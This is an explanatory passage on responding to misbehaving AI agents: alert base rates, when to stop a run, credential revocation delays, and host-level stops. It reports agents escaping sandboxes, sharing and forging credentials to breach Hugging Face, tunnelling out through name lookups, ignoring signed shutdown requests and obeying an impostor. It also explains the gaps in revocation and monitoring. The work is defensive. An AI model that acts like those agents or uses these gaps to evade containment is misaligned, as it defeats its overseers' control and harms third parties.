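Wijk and colleagues had another clue, because agents on the July message board named themselves. Even so, the researchers first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Two agents with the same task had both used the name, and the later one added a suffix to distinguish itself. Many of the timestamps in the researchers' data were reconstructed and may contain small errors.

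The agent that used a credential may not be the one that obtained it. In July, an investigator who stopped only the agents seen logging in to Hugging Face could have missed the one that had found and posted the credentials.

Giving each run its own credential from the start makes it far easier to tell from the log which run was responsible. If several agents share a credential, the operator shouldn't delay an urgent stop to work out which one misused it. It can stop every agent that holds the credential and investigate afterwards. That may interrupt a great deal of legitimate work, so the decision should take into account how likely the alarm is to be real.

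### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 agents a day, and ten of them really are using something without permission. A detector catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of innocent runs. (These figures are invented, but the detector would be a respectable one.)

The detector catches 9.5 of the ten real cases on an average day. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990 runs, which is about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 0.9% of alerts are real, because there are about ten thousand times as many innocent runs as real cases.

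A second detector can change this a lot. Suppose it has the same error rates but checks something different, such as identity requests instead of reasoning. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the second wrongly flags only 1% of the first one's false alarms.

| When the operator raises an alert | Real cases caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
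| The first detector fires | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Either detector fires | 9.98 | 1,990 | 0.5% |
| Both fire, with independent errors | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |
| Both fire, but the second repeats a tenth of the first's false alarms | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |

Requiring both signals makes an alert about fifty times as likely to be real, but misses about one real case a day instead of one every two days. It also makes human review possible. At half an hour per alert, reviewing everything the first detector flags would take about 500 hours a day, while reviewing only what both detectors flag would take less than ten.

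The bottom row is probably more realistic. Two detectors that both react to an unusual software installation will make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement confirms less than the operator thinks. One detector that reads network records and another that reads the agent's reasoning make a better pair than two that read the same log.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection combined thousands of signals, according to Bloch. Elastic sells a product that groups alerts in a similar way, and demonstrated it on a replay of the intrusion that Elastic built from public reports and mock data. That is a weak test, because the hard part is grouping alerts amid a real company's ordinary traffic.

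The starting rate matters as much as the detector. If 3,000 of the 100,000 runs were real cases, the first detector alone would produce about 2,850 true alarms and 970 false ones, so about three in four alarms would be real. OpenAI's July test was closer to this than to the first example, with about 1,200 of its tens of thousands of agents using the forbidden message board. An operator should therefore take an alarm from a hacking test with the safeguards off more seriously than the same alarm from an agent that formats spreadsheets. But innocent runs in a hacking test also look suspicious, so the false-alarm rate would rise, and responders may get used to dismissing the alarms.

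### Stopping at once or watching first

An operator that believes an alert may still hesitate to stop the agent. Watching for a while might show which accounts the agent has opened, which machines it has reached and where it is sending data. Stopping it too early could leave footholds that nobody knows about.

*SecRespond* (2026), a set of tests of how well AI agents investigate break-ins, includes a case in which an intruder has installed a cryptocurrency miner and disguised it as a routine database process. The intruder has also left an extra login key, a scheduled job, and two scripts that run when somebody logs in or the machine starts. The investigator receives two alerts, but both are about the intruder's connection to the outside. Somebody who closed the connection and killed the miner would see the alerts stop, and might well believe the break-in was dealt with while the key, the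 job and the scripts were still in place.

The test gives the investigator a copy of the machine's disk with all the footholds on it, so it doesn't show that the intruder has to be left active and watched for anyone to find them. An operator can often get a similar copy by cutting the machine's network connection and copying what is on it before changing anything else. The operator can also still read its own agents' transcripts after the agents stop. A victim in Hugging Face's position has no transcripts, so it would learn more from watching than an operator would, but it would also risk more by doing so.

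Waiting is riskier with agents because they work quickly. According to OpenAI, the agents inside Hugging Face went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Agents that can communicate can also warn each other, so it is safer to stop a group all at once than one at a time.

The choice can be written as a rule. The operator should stop when the probability that the case is real, multiplied by the expected harm of waiting, exceeds the cost of a needless stop:

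*p* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the alert is real. *H* is the extra harm the operator should expect from waiting instead of stopping the agent now, if the alert is real. Anything useful the operator would learn only by watching the agent reduces *H*. *C* is the loss from stopping an innocent agent, mostly lost work and idle machines.

Suppose that, with the detectors from the previous example, waiting half an hour in a real case does $1 million of harm on average. Pausing only the flagged run for that half hour costs $20, while pausing the whole evaluation costs $100,000.

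When only the first detector fires, *p* is 0.94% and the expected harm of waiting is $9,400. The operator should pause the flagged run, even though the alarm is almost certainly false, because pausing it costs only $20. The rest of the evaluation can continue, because pausing everything would cost $100,000 and is worthwhile only when *p* is above 10%. If both detectors fire and their errors are independent, *p* rises to 47% and the expected harm to about $470,000, so the operator should pause everything.

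An operator can act on weak evidence if it can stop a single agent with little disruption. If it can only shut down a whole cluster, it has to wait until it is fairly sure the access is unauthorised, and by then the agent may have gained much more. Operators therefore have good reason to build small, reversible stops in advance.

The rule's weak point is *H*. The responders in June already knew what the agents were doing, but they were probably wrong about how much harm could follow. Much of that harm fell on another company, and an operator may be tempted to leave such harm out of its estimate. Because *H* is an average over all possible outcomes, a small chance of disaster can dominate it, so an operator that has no idea what *H* is should probably not treat it as small.

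Current official guidance contains no such formula. In April 2025 the US standards body NIST replaced its incident-response guide with Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, which fits incident response into NIST's general cybersecurity framework. It treats containment as an outcome to achieve and gives no numerical threshold for stopping an intrusion. Revision 2, from 2012, was more specific. It told responders to weigh the potential damage, the need for evidence and the loss of service, and warned that an organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the intruder then attacks someone else. In 2020 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, stressed the opposite risk in joint advice with agencies from four other countries, warning that hasty action can destroy evidence and tip off the intruder.

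The rule allows for all these considerations, since each belongs in *H* or *C*. But the advice about tipping off an intruder assumes the intruder will come back later by another route. That assumption fits a human spy better than an agent whose operator can end its run. The advice still applies if the agent may have left a copy of itself or another program running elsewhere.

### OpenAI's rules since August 2026

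Under new rules announced on 18 August, OpenAI aims to notify its security and research teams within 30 minutes after an automated monitor finds something concerning in an agent's reasoning or actions. The most severe alerts, such as those for an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page somebody at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

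Under this rule, the run is paused if doubt remains, instead of continuing as it did in June. This makes sense in terms of *p*, *H* and *C*, because if half an hour of investigation fails to explain a severe alert, that should raise the probability that it is real, and a pause usually does less harm than a break-in. Paging people only for severe alerts also keeps the number of false alarms manageable.

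The two limits allow about an hour between a monitor's finding and a pause, and the first limit is only a goal. A pause within an hour would have prevented much of the damage on 19 July, because according to OpenAI's timeline, agents had read the 956 secrets two hours and forty minutes after the alert. However, the limits apply only once a monitor finds something, so they don't cover activity that the monitors miss. OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages do not respond.

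A real case tested the rules on 20 September, and the decision to stop the access took too long. An agent in training had to identify the writer of a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that name lookups could still reach the internet, and used them to send questions to a public chatbot. Fourteen of the questions contained clues from its task, and in four it asked how to get further access to the web. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, well within the goal.

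The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), this led to confusion about whether anybody should stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, though the rule allows only half an hour. People seem to have taken the missing automatic stop to mean that no stop was necessary. A rule for responders should cover this case explicitly, since a stop mechanism that has failed looks the same as one whose conditions for stopping haven't been met.

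OpenAI says that if the new monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, and the detection on 20 September lends it some support. But no outside test of the monitoring seems to have been published, and Wijk and colleagues, who had the best access of any outsiders, did not examine it.

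OpenAI's test may also have benefited from hindsight. OpenAI says that, for its review of past runs, it improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. If the monitor behind the claim had the same improvements, it was partly built to recognise the case on which OpenAI judged it. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not seen, and would report how many harmless runs it flagged. OpenAI has not given the number of harmless runs flagged in July, so outsiders cannot tell whether the early page would have stood out or been one of hundreds.

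## Cancelling credentials and sessions

An operator usually revokes an agent's access by deleting a key or disabling an account. The agent may keep working for seconds, minutes or hours afterwards, because the change is recorded in one place and the services that accept the credential may be in many others.

### What happens after someone presses delete

Suppose the online shop's agent uses a token to read customer orders from a storage service. To cancel the token, the issuer (the service that gave it out) first records that it is no longer valid. That record then spreads to the issuer's other servers, which may be on several continents. Finally, the storage service must refuse the token the next time the agent presents it.

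Whether a service rejects a cancelled token depends on how it checks tokens. Some services query the issuer about each token, so a cancellation takes effect as soon as the record reaches the server that answers. Others check the token locally. Many tokens carry an expiry time and a signature made with the issuer's signing key, so a service can confirm that a token is genuine and unexpired without contacting the issuer. Local checks are fast and work even when the issuer is down, but cancelling a token doesn't change its signature, so a service that checks only locally will accept a cancelled token until it expires.

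Many of these tokens follow OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program use an account without knowing its password. The program receives an access token, which it uses to access the service, and often a refresh token, which it sends only to the issuer to get a new access token. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 14 days or more and its access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes, according to *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold* (Mohammad, 2024).

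The OAuth revocation standard, RFC 7009 (2013), defines an address where a program can send a token it wants the issuer to cancel. Issuers must support this for refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends it for access tokens. It also recommends that when issuers cancel a refresh token, they cancel the access tokens that came from the same grant of permission.

RFC 7009 works better for logging a user out of an app than for responding to an intrusion. An agent that is misusing a token is unlikely to submit it for cancellation, so a responder has to find a copy of the token or act on the account behind it. The standard also doesn't define a way to notify the services that accept the token that it has been cancelled. A service can check with the issuer through a companion standard called token introspection, but it has to keep checking.

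The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, finalised its Shared Signals Framework and Continuous Access Evaluation Profile in September 2025. They let issuers and services notify each other of events such as a disabled account. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes Microsoft's version, generally available since January 2022, in which a service can refuse a token even if its signature is valid and it has not expired. This works only if both the issuer and the service support it.

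### What survives the cancellation

An API key is a long string that a program sends with every request, and it often has no expiry date. A cloud role is a set of permissions that a program can take on for a session, using temporary credentials. The table compares these with passwords and OAuth tokens.

| Credential | What cancelling it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Password | New logins with that password | Open sessions and tokens the agent already has |
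| API key | Requests that use the key | Requests that reach a server without the new record |
| Refresh token | Issue of further access tokens | The current access token, unless the issuer cancels that too |
| Short-lived access token | Requests to services that check with the issuer | Requests to services that check locally, until the token expires |
| Cloud role session | Requests made in that session | New sessions, if the agent can still take on the role |

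### How the large providers end live sessions

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, checks a credential's permissions on every request, so the owner can remove all of a temporary credential's permissions without waiting for it to expire. Such credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. Role sessions last an hour by default, and owners can extend them to 12 hours.

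AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that attaches a rule to a role, blocking every session that began before a set time. AWS sets that time about 30 seconds in the future to cover sessions that start while the rule is spreading. The rule also blocks everybody else who is using the role, and they may lose unsaved work. It doesn't affect a user's long-term keys or sessions that start after the cut-off, so an agent that can still take on the role can start a new session.

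Google Cloud treats people's accounts and programs' accounts differently. For a person's account, the owner can cancel a refresh token, which also cancels the access tokens that came with it. For a service account, which belongs to a program, Google Cloud warns that nobody can revoke an access token. These tokens last up to an hour by default, or up to 12 hours if the owner has extended them. To cut off access before then, the owner has to disable the account, delete it or add a policy that denies it access. Google advises waiting at least an hour before re-enabling a disabled account, and longer if the owner has extended token lifetimes, because a stolen token that hasn't expired could start working again.

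The delay depends on how the owner removes the permission. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a policy change typically takes effect in 2 minutes, but may take 7 minutes or longer. Removing an account from a group typically takes several minutes and may take hours, and removals generally spread more slowly than additions. An owner who needs to cut off access quickly should therefore change the policy directly.

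Entra, Microsoft's identity service, issues access tokens that last an hour by default. With continuous access evaluation, services such as Exchange and SharePoint receive a notice when an administrator disables a user, resets a password or revokes the user's sessions. Microsoft says the change usually takes effect almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. Because these notices allow services to cut off access before a token expires, the tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours.

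Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) is more cautious about the longer lifetime, and accepts Microsoft's reasoning only if applications support the system properly. This caution seems right, since a service that missed a notice could keep accepting a token for more than a day. Coverage has been growing, though. Microsoft (2025) added Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, where a disabled user could previously keep access for up to an hour.

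Microsoft's system doesn't support guest accounts, and someone editing a shared Office document may keep access until they close it. Changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day to take effect, so Microsoft tells administrators to revoke the user's sessions if the change is urgent. The events that trigger a notice all concern user accounts, so an operator whose agents run under accounts made for programs should check separately what happens when it disables such an account.

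Kubernetes, a program that manages clusters, can tie a token to the pod that uses it. It rejects the token once the pod is gone or, if the deletion is still pending, from 60 seconds after the recorded deletion time. This suits agents because stopping the agent's program also cancels its credential. However, it depends on the service submitting the token to the cluster for review, as described in Kubernetes' *KEP-1205*. A service that checks only the signature would still accept the token until it expires, which takes an hour by default according to *Kubernetes service account tokens*, a guide on a personal site.

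### Measured delays

Providers' documentation gives typical delays, but a 2026 test found a much longer one. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes ten trials by the security firm Aikido. In each, Aikido created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until the key had not worked for several minutes.

In Aikido's tests, deleted Google keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16, although Google told users that a deleted key could no longer make requests. The delay seems avoidable even at Google's size, because a newer type of key for its Gemini models stopped working in about a minute and service-account keys in about five seconds. Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report on 22 May as a top-priority bug, so these figures may be out of date. The longest possible delay may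 also exceed the one measured, because Aikido limited how fast it sent requests.

Access didn't decline steadily either. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Someone who tested the key once at that point in the second trial would have had a 95% chance of a refusal, and could easily have concluded that the key no longer worked. A responder should test a cancelled credential repeatedly, from several places, and watch the logs for successful requests. Leon suggests treating the deletion of a Google API key as a 30-minute operation.

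Even a delay of a few seconds can matter. Leon cites research by Eduard Agavriloae on a four-second delay at AWS, during which a deleted key could still be used to create new credentials. According to Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence*, an intruder with enough permissions could in theory detect and reverse a change in the few seconds before it takes effect. Software can react that quickly, though few people could do so by hand.

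The defence is to apply the block at a level that the agent's account can't edit. On AWS this can be a rule for the whole organisation, which overrides the permissions in any one account. AWS's *Revoke user access* assumes that the owner has already prepared such a rule, and AWS recommends automating the steps. Writing the rule during an incident will probably take far more than four seconds.

### How long the agent keeps access

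The delays add up as follows:

remaining access = detection + decision + spread of the revocation + remaining life of tokens that services check only locally

Suppose a monitor takes 10 minutes to detect the agent's activity, staff take 30 minutes to decide (the limit OpenAI set in August for investigating a severe alert), and the revocation takes 1 minute to spread. If the agent's access token still has 60 minutes left at that point, the agent keeps access for 10 + 30 + 1 + 60 = 101 minutes.

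Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the July intrusion, which spanned some 108 hours, so the whole group took about 163 actions an hour. As a rough guide, that rate would allow about 274 actions in 101 minutes. Replacing the one-hour tokens with 5-minute tokens would cut the total to 46 minutes and about 125 actions. The next table keeps detection at 10 minutes and decision at 30, and changes the rest.

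| Credential | Spread | Life after that | Remaining access | Actions at 163 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, checked locally | 1 min | 60 min | 101 min | 274 |
| 5-minute token, checked locally | 1 min | 5 min | 46 min | 125 |
| Token that the service checks with the issuer | 1 min | 0 | 41 min | 111 |
| Microsoft token with the slowest stated notice | 15 min | 0 | 55 min | 149 |
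| Google API key with the slowest measured deletion | 23 min | 0 | 63 min | 171 |
| 12-hour Google service-account token, if the owner deletes only the key | 1 min | 720 min | 761 min | 2,067 |

The action counts measure how many actions the agent could attempt rather than how much damage it would do, since most of the July actions failed and a single successful one could expose hundreds of secrets. The rate also varied a lot. It was about 320 actions an hour on 11 July, the busiest day, and using that rate would nearly double every figure in the last column.

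Counting the token's full 60 minutes is reasonable because a program can usually renew its token before the old one expires. If the agent's program did this just before the revocation reached the issuer, the new token would have the full 60 minutes left, even though a token picked at random has only half its lifetime left on average.

Shorter tokens help most when the operator is already quick. With 5-minute tokens, the decision takes 30 of the 46 minutes, so shortening the tokens further would save little time. Shorter tokens would have made almost no difference to OpenAI's first response, because eight days passed between the first alert and the first revocation, and a one-hour token would have added about half of one per cent to that.

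### The order of work

The formula covers one credential and assumes that the agent can't get another. Much of the work of revocation goes into making that assumption true. Some credentials can produce others, so it is best to deal with them in this order:

1. Stop the issue of new credentials to the agent, by blocking the accounts it logs in with, the roles it can take on and its right to create keys.
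2. Replace every exposed signing key, and make every service refuse tokens signed with the old one.
3. Cancel the agent's refresh tokens.
4. End its open sessions, and block any access tokens that still work.
5. Disable the accounts and keys that the agent created, record them as evidence, then delete them.
6. Replace every secret that the agent could have read.

The first step is to stop new credentials from being issued, because otherwise the later steps have to be repeated. Google tells owners to remove the right to generate service-account tokens from anyone who shouldn't have it. A program installed by the agent may also be able to get new credentials, because cloud machines commonly give temporary ones to the software running on them. According to OpenAI, the program that its agents installed on Hugging Face's workers collected such credentials each time it started on a worker. If the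 owner cancels them while the program is still running, it can get more, so the owner also has to stop the program or block its access to the service that issues them.

Signing keys come next because the issuer has no record of the tokens that an agent makes with a stolen key, so a responder can't look them up and cancel them one by one. Besides the signing material that agents reused on 19 July, OpenAI's report also describes a case on 12 July in which an agent used a token forged from Hugging Face's signing material to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account.

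When an issuer routinely replaces a signing key, it starts signing with the new key but lets services accept the old one until existing tokens expire, so that nobody has to log in again. If an agent has stolen the old key, this would leave its forged tokens working too. The owner has to withdraw the old key at once, which also logs out legitimate users. Services that check tokens locally may keep a copy of the information they use to recognise the old key, so somebody has to make sure each service deletes it.

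Issuing replacement credentials is the last step, and the one most likely to go wrong if done early. Google generally advises creating a new credential, deploying it to every program that needs it, and then revoking the old one. This avoids an outage and works well if somebody has published a key by mistake. But if an agent can still read the owner's secret store, it can get the new credential before the old one is revoked. Google similarly warns that an intruder who still has access to a programmer's computer may copy the new tokens after the programmer logs in again.

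Leaving exposed secrets until the end is risky too, because each one may give access to another system while responders are busy with the first. The solution is to disable the most dangerous secrets immediately and replace them later, although the programs that rely on them will stop working in the meantime. An operator is more likely to accept the interruption if it has decided beforehand which programs it can do without for a few hours.

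Replacing only the secrets that the agent is known to have used is unsafe, though much quicker. Google Cloud notes that copied tokens keep working even after the intruder has lost access to the machine they came from. It also notes that an account with only viewing rights can see a project's API keys, so removing the account doesn't end the access those keys give. After the replacements, Google advises searching the logs for keys, user accounts and login keys created during the incident. Finding one means going back to the fifth step, and possibly to the first.

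### Access passed on to other agents

An agent may divide its task among other agents, often called sub-agents, and give them some of its access. The shop's agent might start one sub-agent to update product photographs and another to answer customers' emails. If each sub-agent has its own credential derived from the agent's, the shop would want cancelling the agent's credential to disable the sub-agents' credentials too.

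AWS offers a version of this within its own service. When a program first takes on a role, the owner can have AWS attach a label called a source identity. The program can't change the label, and it stays attached if the program uses that role to take on another. The owner can then deny access to every session with that label without interrupting other users of the same roles. This works only if somebody set the label at the start. A session's ordinary name is less reliable because it can change each time a program moves from one role to another.

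Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a system that would work between organisations. A registry would record each agent and the person or company responsible for it. Revoking the first agent's authority would invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents, without a separate instruction for each. (Whether the revocation also ends the responsible company's legal liability for what the agent does is a separate question.)

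The proposal depends on each outside service checking the credential. A service can keep a copy of the registry's records instead of consulting the registry each time, so it may learn of a revocation late. Blycha and colleagues accept this, and say that a service that hasn't received the news will stop relying on the credential only when it expires. The expiry time therefore limits how long a revoked credential can keep working, and for a sub-agent at such a service it is again the last term of the formula.

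A service outside the system would not check the registry. Suppose the shop's email sub-agent uses its derived credential to get an ordinary API key from the email provider. The provider issued that key, so cancelling the shop's original grant won't cancel it unless the provider has recorded the connection between them. A sub-agent that received a copy of the first agent's password has no separate credential to cancel, but changing the password would at least block its next login.

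One cancellation can therefore end all delegated access only if every credential carries a record of where it came from and every service checks that record. Blycha and colleagues describe a design for this but report no test of it, and they list empirical validation among their open questions. Until such a system exists across many companies, an operator needs its own list of every sub-agent and the credentials each has obtained.

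### Giving each agent its own identity

There is still no settled standard for identifying agents. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation published a white paper that found existing standards adequate for simple cases inside one organisation but weaker when agents cross between organisations or delegate to one another. In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper that proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and asked for comments. Both documents are early, and neither sets requirements that an operator could be checked against.

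Operators can already use some of this technology. Blycha and colleagues mention the newer version of OAuth, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, and SPIFFE, a standard that gives each workload its own identity. They also describe OpenShell, an NVIDIA program that runs agents in sandboxes. When a sandbox restarts, OpenShell issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones, so any credentials an agent saved before the restart should no longer work. Blycha and colleagues warn that these tools are changing quickly.

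The basic arrangement gives each run its own credential, which has only the permissions its task needs and expires soon after the run ends. This avoids the problems of the credential that OpenAI's workloads shared. Some systems don't allow lifetimes as short as the 5 minutes in the earlier example. AWS's temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes, and tokens issued by Kubernetes last at least 10.

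The extra renewal requests are unlikely to be the main drawback of short-lived tokens. If an operator runs 10,000 agents at once, each with its own token, the issuer handles about 3 renewals a second with one-hour tokens and about 33 with 5-minute tokens. An organisation that can run 10,000 agents should be able to manage that.

Reliability is a bigger problem. If agents renew their tokens only at expiry, a ten-minute outage at the issuer will cut off about one in six agents with one-hour tokens and all agents with five-minute tokens. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes for its own tokens and found that they made its services less reliable and more annoying to use, without eliminating the risk. Those services were mostly office software used by people, and interrupting an agent may matter less than interrupting a meeting. Still, an operator should test what its agents do when a renewal fails,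 because the July agents looked for other credentials when they met obstacles.

Somebody also has to create the identities, decide what each may do, and remove them when the run ends. If removal fails, the operator accumulates thousands of forgotten credentials, which is worse than having a few that it knows about. Automating removal is therefore as important as automating issuance.

Agents can also undermine separate credentials by sharing them, as the July agents did on their message board. Some systems can tie a token to one machine. Office 365 for IT Pros describes Microsoft's version, called token protection, which is meant to stop someone from using a stolen refresh token to get access tokens on another device. It would not help against an agent already running on the device its token is tied to.

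## Stopping the processes and reclaiming the machines

A program needs a credential only when it requests access to something. Once running, it can keep using the processor, reading files on its own machine and sending data over connections that are already open. Suppose the online shop's agent has started a program that copies the customer list to an outside address. Cancelling the agent's credentials may prevent the program from fetching new records, but it will keep sending the ones it has until somebody stops it.

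### What has to stop besides the agent

The operator stops the agent itself by ending its loop, usually by shutting down the harness. Much of what the agent set up can outlast it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), a design paper from Australia's national science agency, mentions work handed to other agents, actions scheduled for later, programs that run independently, and saved instructions that other agents may still follow.

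Reid and colleagues recommend that a coordinating agent pass any shutdown on to its sub-agents. This fails if the coordinating agent has crashed or doesn't cooperate, so they also recommend a time limit for each sub-agent and a cap on how many can run. If up to 12 sub-agents can run for 30 minutes each, a failed shutdown would leave at most six hours of agent work in total, provided the agents can't change either limit.

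Many clusters also restart programs automatically. Kubernetes can keep a set number of copies of a program running, so if a responder ends one copy, another will soon replace it. The responder has to change the instruction that sets the number, along with any scheduled jobs and start-up scripts that would restart the program. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, adds queues of waiting tasks, which the operator should freeze so that no machine picks up the next one.

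An agent can also run programs through a build pipeline, which automatically tests and publishes software when somebody changes the code. According to OpenAI, a code change that an agent proposed at Hugging Face on 13 July triggered the pipeline, which ran a small program that contacted an outside address. Responders therefore have to cancel pending builds and check what recent ones ran and published.

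Agents can also open a network to outside traffic. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents created load balancers that may have exposed part of the research environment. Load balancers accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal servers, and they keep working after the agent that created them has stopped. OpenAI has since blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers.

Stopping the agent can sometimes trigger another task. Lu gives the example of a program that begins a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, and says the operator must disable that task before stopping the agent. NIST's 2012 incident guide described a similar danger in ordinary break-ins, where malicious software may overwrite a disk after losing its connection.

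It is therefore best to disable whatever can start programs before ending the programs. To do this selectively, the operator needs a record of everything each agent started, kept where agents can't alter it. Without that record, the operator will probably have to stop unrelated work as well.

### Putting the stop out of the agent's reach

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded tasks to test whether agents obey. Each request carries a signature that the agent can check to tell a real order from a fake. Some agents still did not comply, and one reason they gave was that the task had priority. Agents can also obey someone they should refuse. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed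 his display name to match the owner's.

Telling the agent to stop is still worth trying when it is doing something harmless, because it can then finish tidily. In an emergency, the operator needs a stop mechanism that works whether or not the agent agrees, and that the agent doesn't have the privileges to change.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent designed to take control of machines and copy itself. The researchers ran it inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Software called a hypervisor, running on the real computer (the host), kept the virtual machines separate. The researchers expected the agent to gain administrator rights inside the virtual machines, where it could have disabled any firewall or stop program. On several occasions it rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. The researchers therefore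 put all their enforcement on the host or on supporting machines outside the agent's control.

Their design had four layers:

1. A firewall on the host dropped all traffic leaving the virtual machines unless a rule allowed it.
2. A separate server answered web requests with copies saved before the experiment, so downloads worked without a connection to the internet.
3. Further rules blocked outgoing traffic from the laboratory's own servers.
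4. The agent needed a permit from the host before it could start. This guarded only against accidental launches elsewhere, since anyone with the source code could remove the check.

A watchdog program checked every 60 seconds that web traffic still went to the separate server, and restored the route if it had changed.

Guan and colleagues built all this for containment, but the host is also a good place from which to stop an agent, because it can pause or delete a virtual machine without help from anything inside it. A flaw in the hypervisor could still let an agent out, and connecting graphics processors directly to some virtual machines weakened the separation. After the experiments, the team found a firewall rule that would have let an agent send one-way messages to a few services on the host. They judged the risk low and described a fix.

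The experiments proceeded safely, but that is limited evidence about stronger agents. The worm ran on a model small enough for one graphics processor, and no one had shown that it could attack a hypervisor. By contrast, the July agents at OpenAI found several new flaws in other software.

In OpenAI's July incident, one boundary failed on 9 July when an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked the agent's attempt to reach the internet, but it then got out through the package server, which the controls allowed it to use. Ten days later, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape from a container, a lighter form of isolation in which programs share the core of the machine's operating system. OpenAI now requires its research sandboxes to use small virtual machines.

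| Where the stop sits | What it can do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | End the loop tidily | The agent ignores the order, obeys an impostor or alters the harness |
| Operating system | End any program on that machine | An agent with administrator rights disables it |
| Host beneath the virtual machine | Pause or delete the whole virtual machine | The agent exploits the hypervisor or already has access to the host |
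| Network | Cut the agent off from the internet, other machines and a hosted model | The agent finds another route; local programs keep running |
| Separate hardware | Block traffic even if the agent controls the host | Traffic takes a path the hardware doesn't cover, or its rules permit the harmful action |

Such controls can be much simpler than the agent they restrain. Lu points out that a firewall can block internet access without analysing the agent's plan, and that checking whether a program is still running is easier than solving the agent's task.

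### Has anyone tested NVIDIA's hardware quarantine?

The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) announced a hardware stop called Sentry on 28 September, as part of a wider design for running agents safely. The agent runs on one processor and Sentry runs on another, a BlueField-4, which handles the server's network traffic. In NVIDIA's design, the server's only path to the AI model goes through the BlueField-4, so blocking that path would leave the agent unable to plan.

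In a fuller account, *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, NVIDIA (2026) says Sentry inspects the agent's messages, checks its requests against the operator's rules and reads the server's memory for signs of tampering. The company claims Sentry can contain a threat "in milliseconds". Nobody outside NVIDIA seems to have published a test of this claim. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* attributes the figure to NVIDIA, and Blycha and colleagues rely on NVIDIA's press release when they describe the quarantine.

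The claim is plausible, since hardware can block network traffic very quickly. But the milliseconds are presumably counted from when Sentry recognises a violation. If recognition takes 15 minutes, as it did at OpenAI on 20 September, the speed of the block hardly matters. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* leaves open whether Sentry can reliably recognise misbehaviour, and notes that the result depends on how the operator sets the rules. A rule that let agents use the package server would have allowed much of what they did in July.

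Sentry's coverage also has gaps. According to the technology reseller WWT, traffic between graphics processors in the same rack bypasses the BlueField-4, as does traffic on InfiniBand, a fast network often used for training. NVIDIA's software can still collect information about the InfiniBand traffic. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) adds that Sentry needs supported hardware, so operators with ordinary servers can't simply install it. They can use OpenShell, the software part of the design, which controls agents from the operating system.

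### What a sudden stop can damage

A program that ends partway through a job may leave some steps undone. If the shop's agent is issuing a refund, the payment may go through without the order record changing, and a replacement agent may then pay the customer again. Databases usually recover from an interruption, but files and transactions spread across several services may not.

Stopping a training run destroys the work it has done since it last saved its progress. If a run uses 1,000 processors at $3 an hour each and saves every hour, stopping it at a random moment would waste half an hour of computing on average, or $1,500. That is small compared with the harm from a serious intrusion, though a run that saves once a day would lose $36,000 on average.

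Kubernetes normally signals a program to shut down, then ends it by force if it is still running after 30 seconds. That delay is sensible for a database but risky for an agent, which may use the time to start something else. The operator can cut the agent's network connection and stop the agent immediately, while letting authorised programs close normally. If the agent runs an essential service, Lu recommends having a trusted replacement take over first.

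### Saving evidence before wiping anything

A machine's memory holds running programs, open connections and sometimes decrypted keys, most of which disappear when the power goes off. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) advises collecting the shortest-lived evidence first, and not shutting the machine down until all the evidence has been collected.

That advice suits a compromised server better than an agent that is still breaking into systems. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the host can avoid the conflict by pausing the machine and saving its memory and disk together. The pause also freezes any trap inside that machine, but not traps on other machines. Investigators should keep the saved copy off the network, because it may contain working credentials and restarting it would restart the agent's programs.

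### Cleaning or rebuilding

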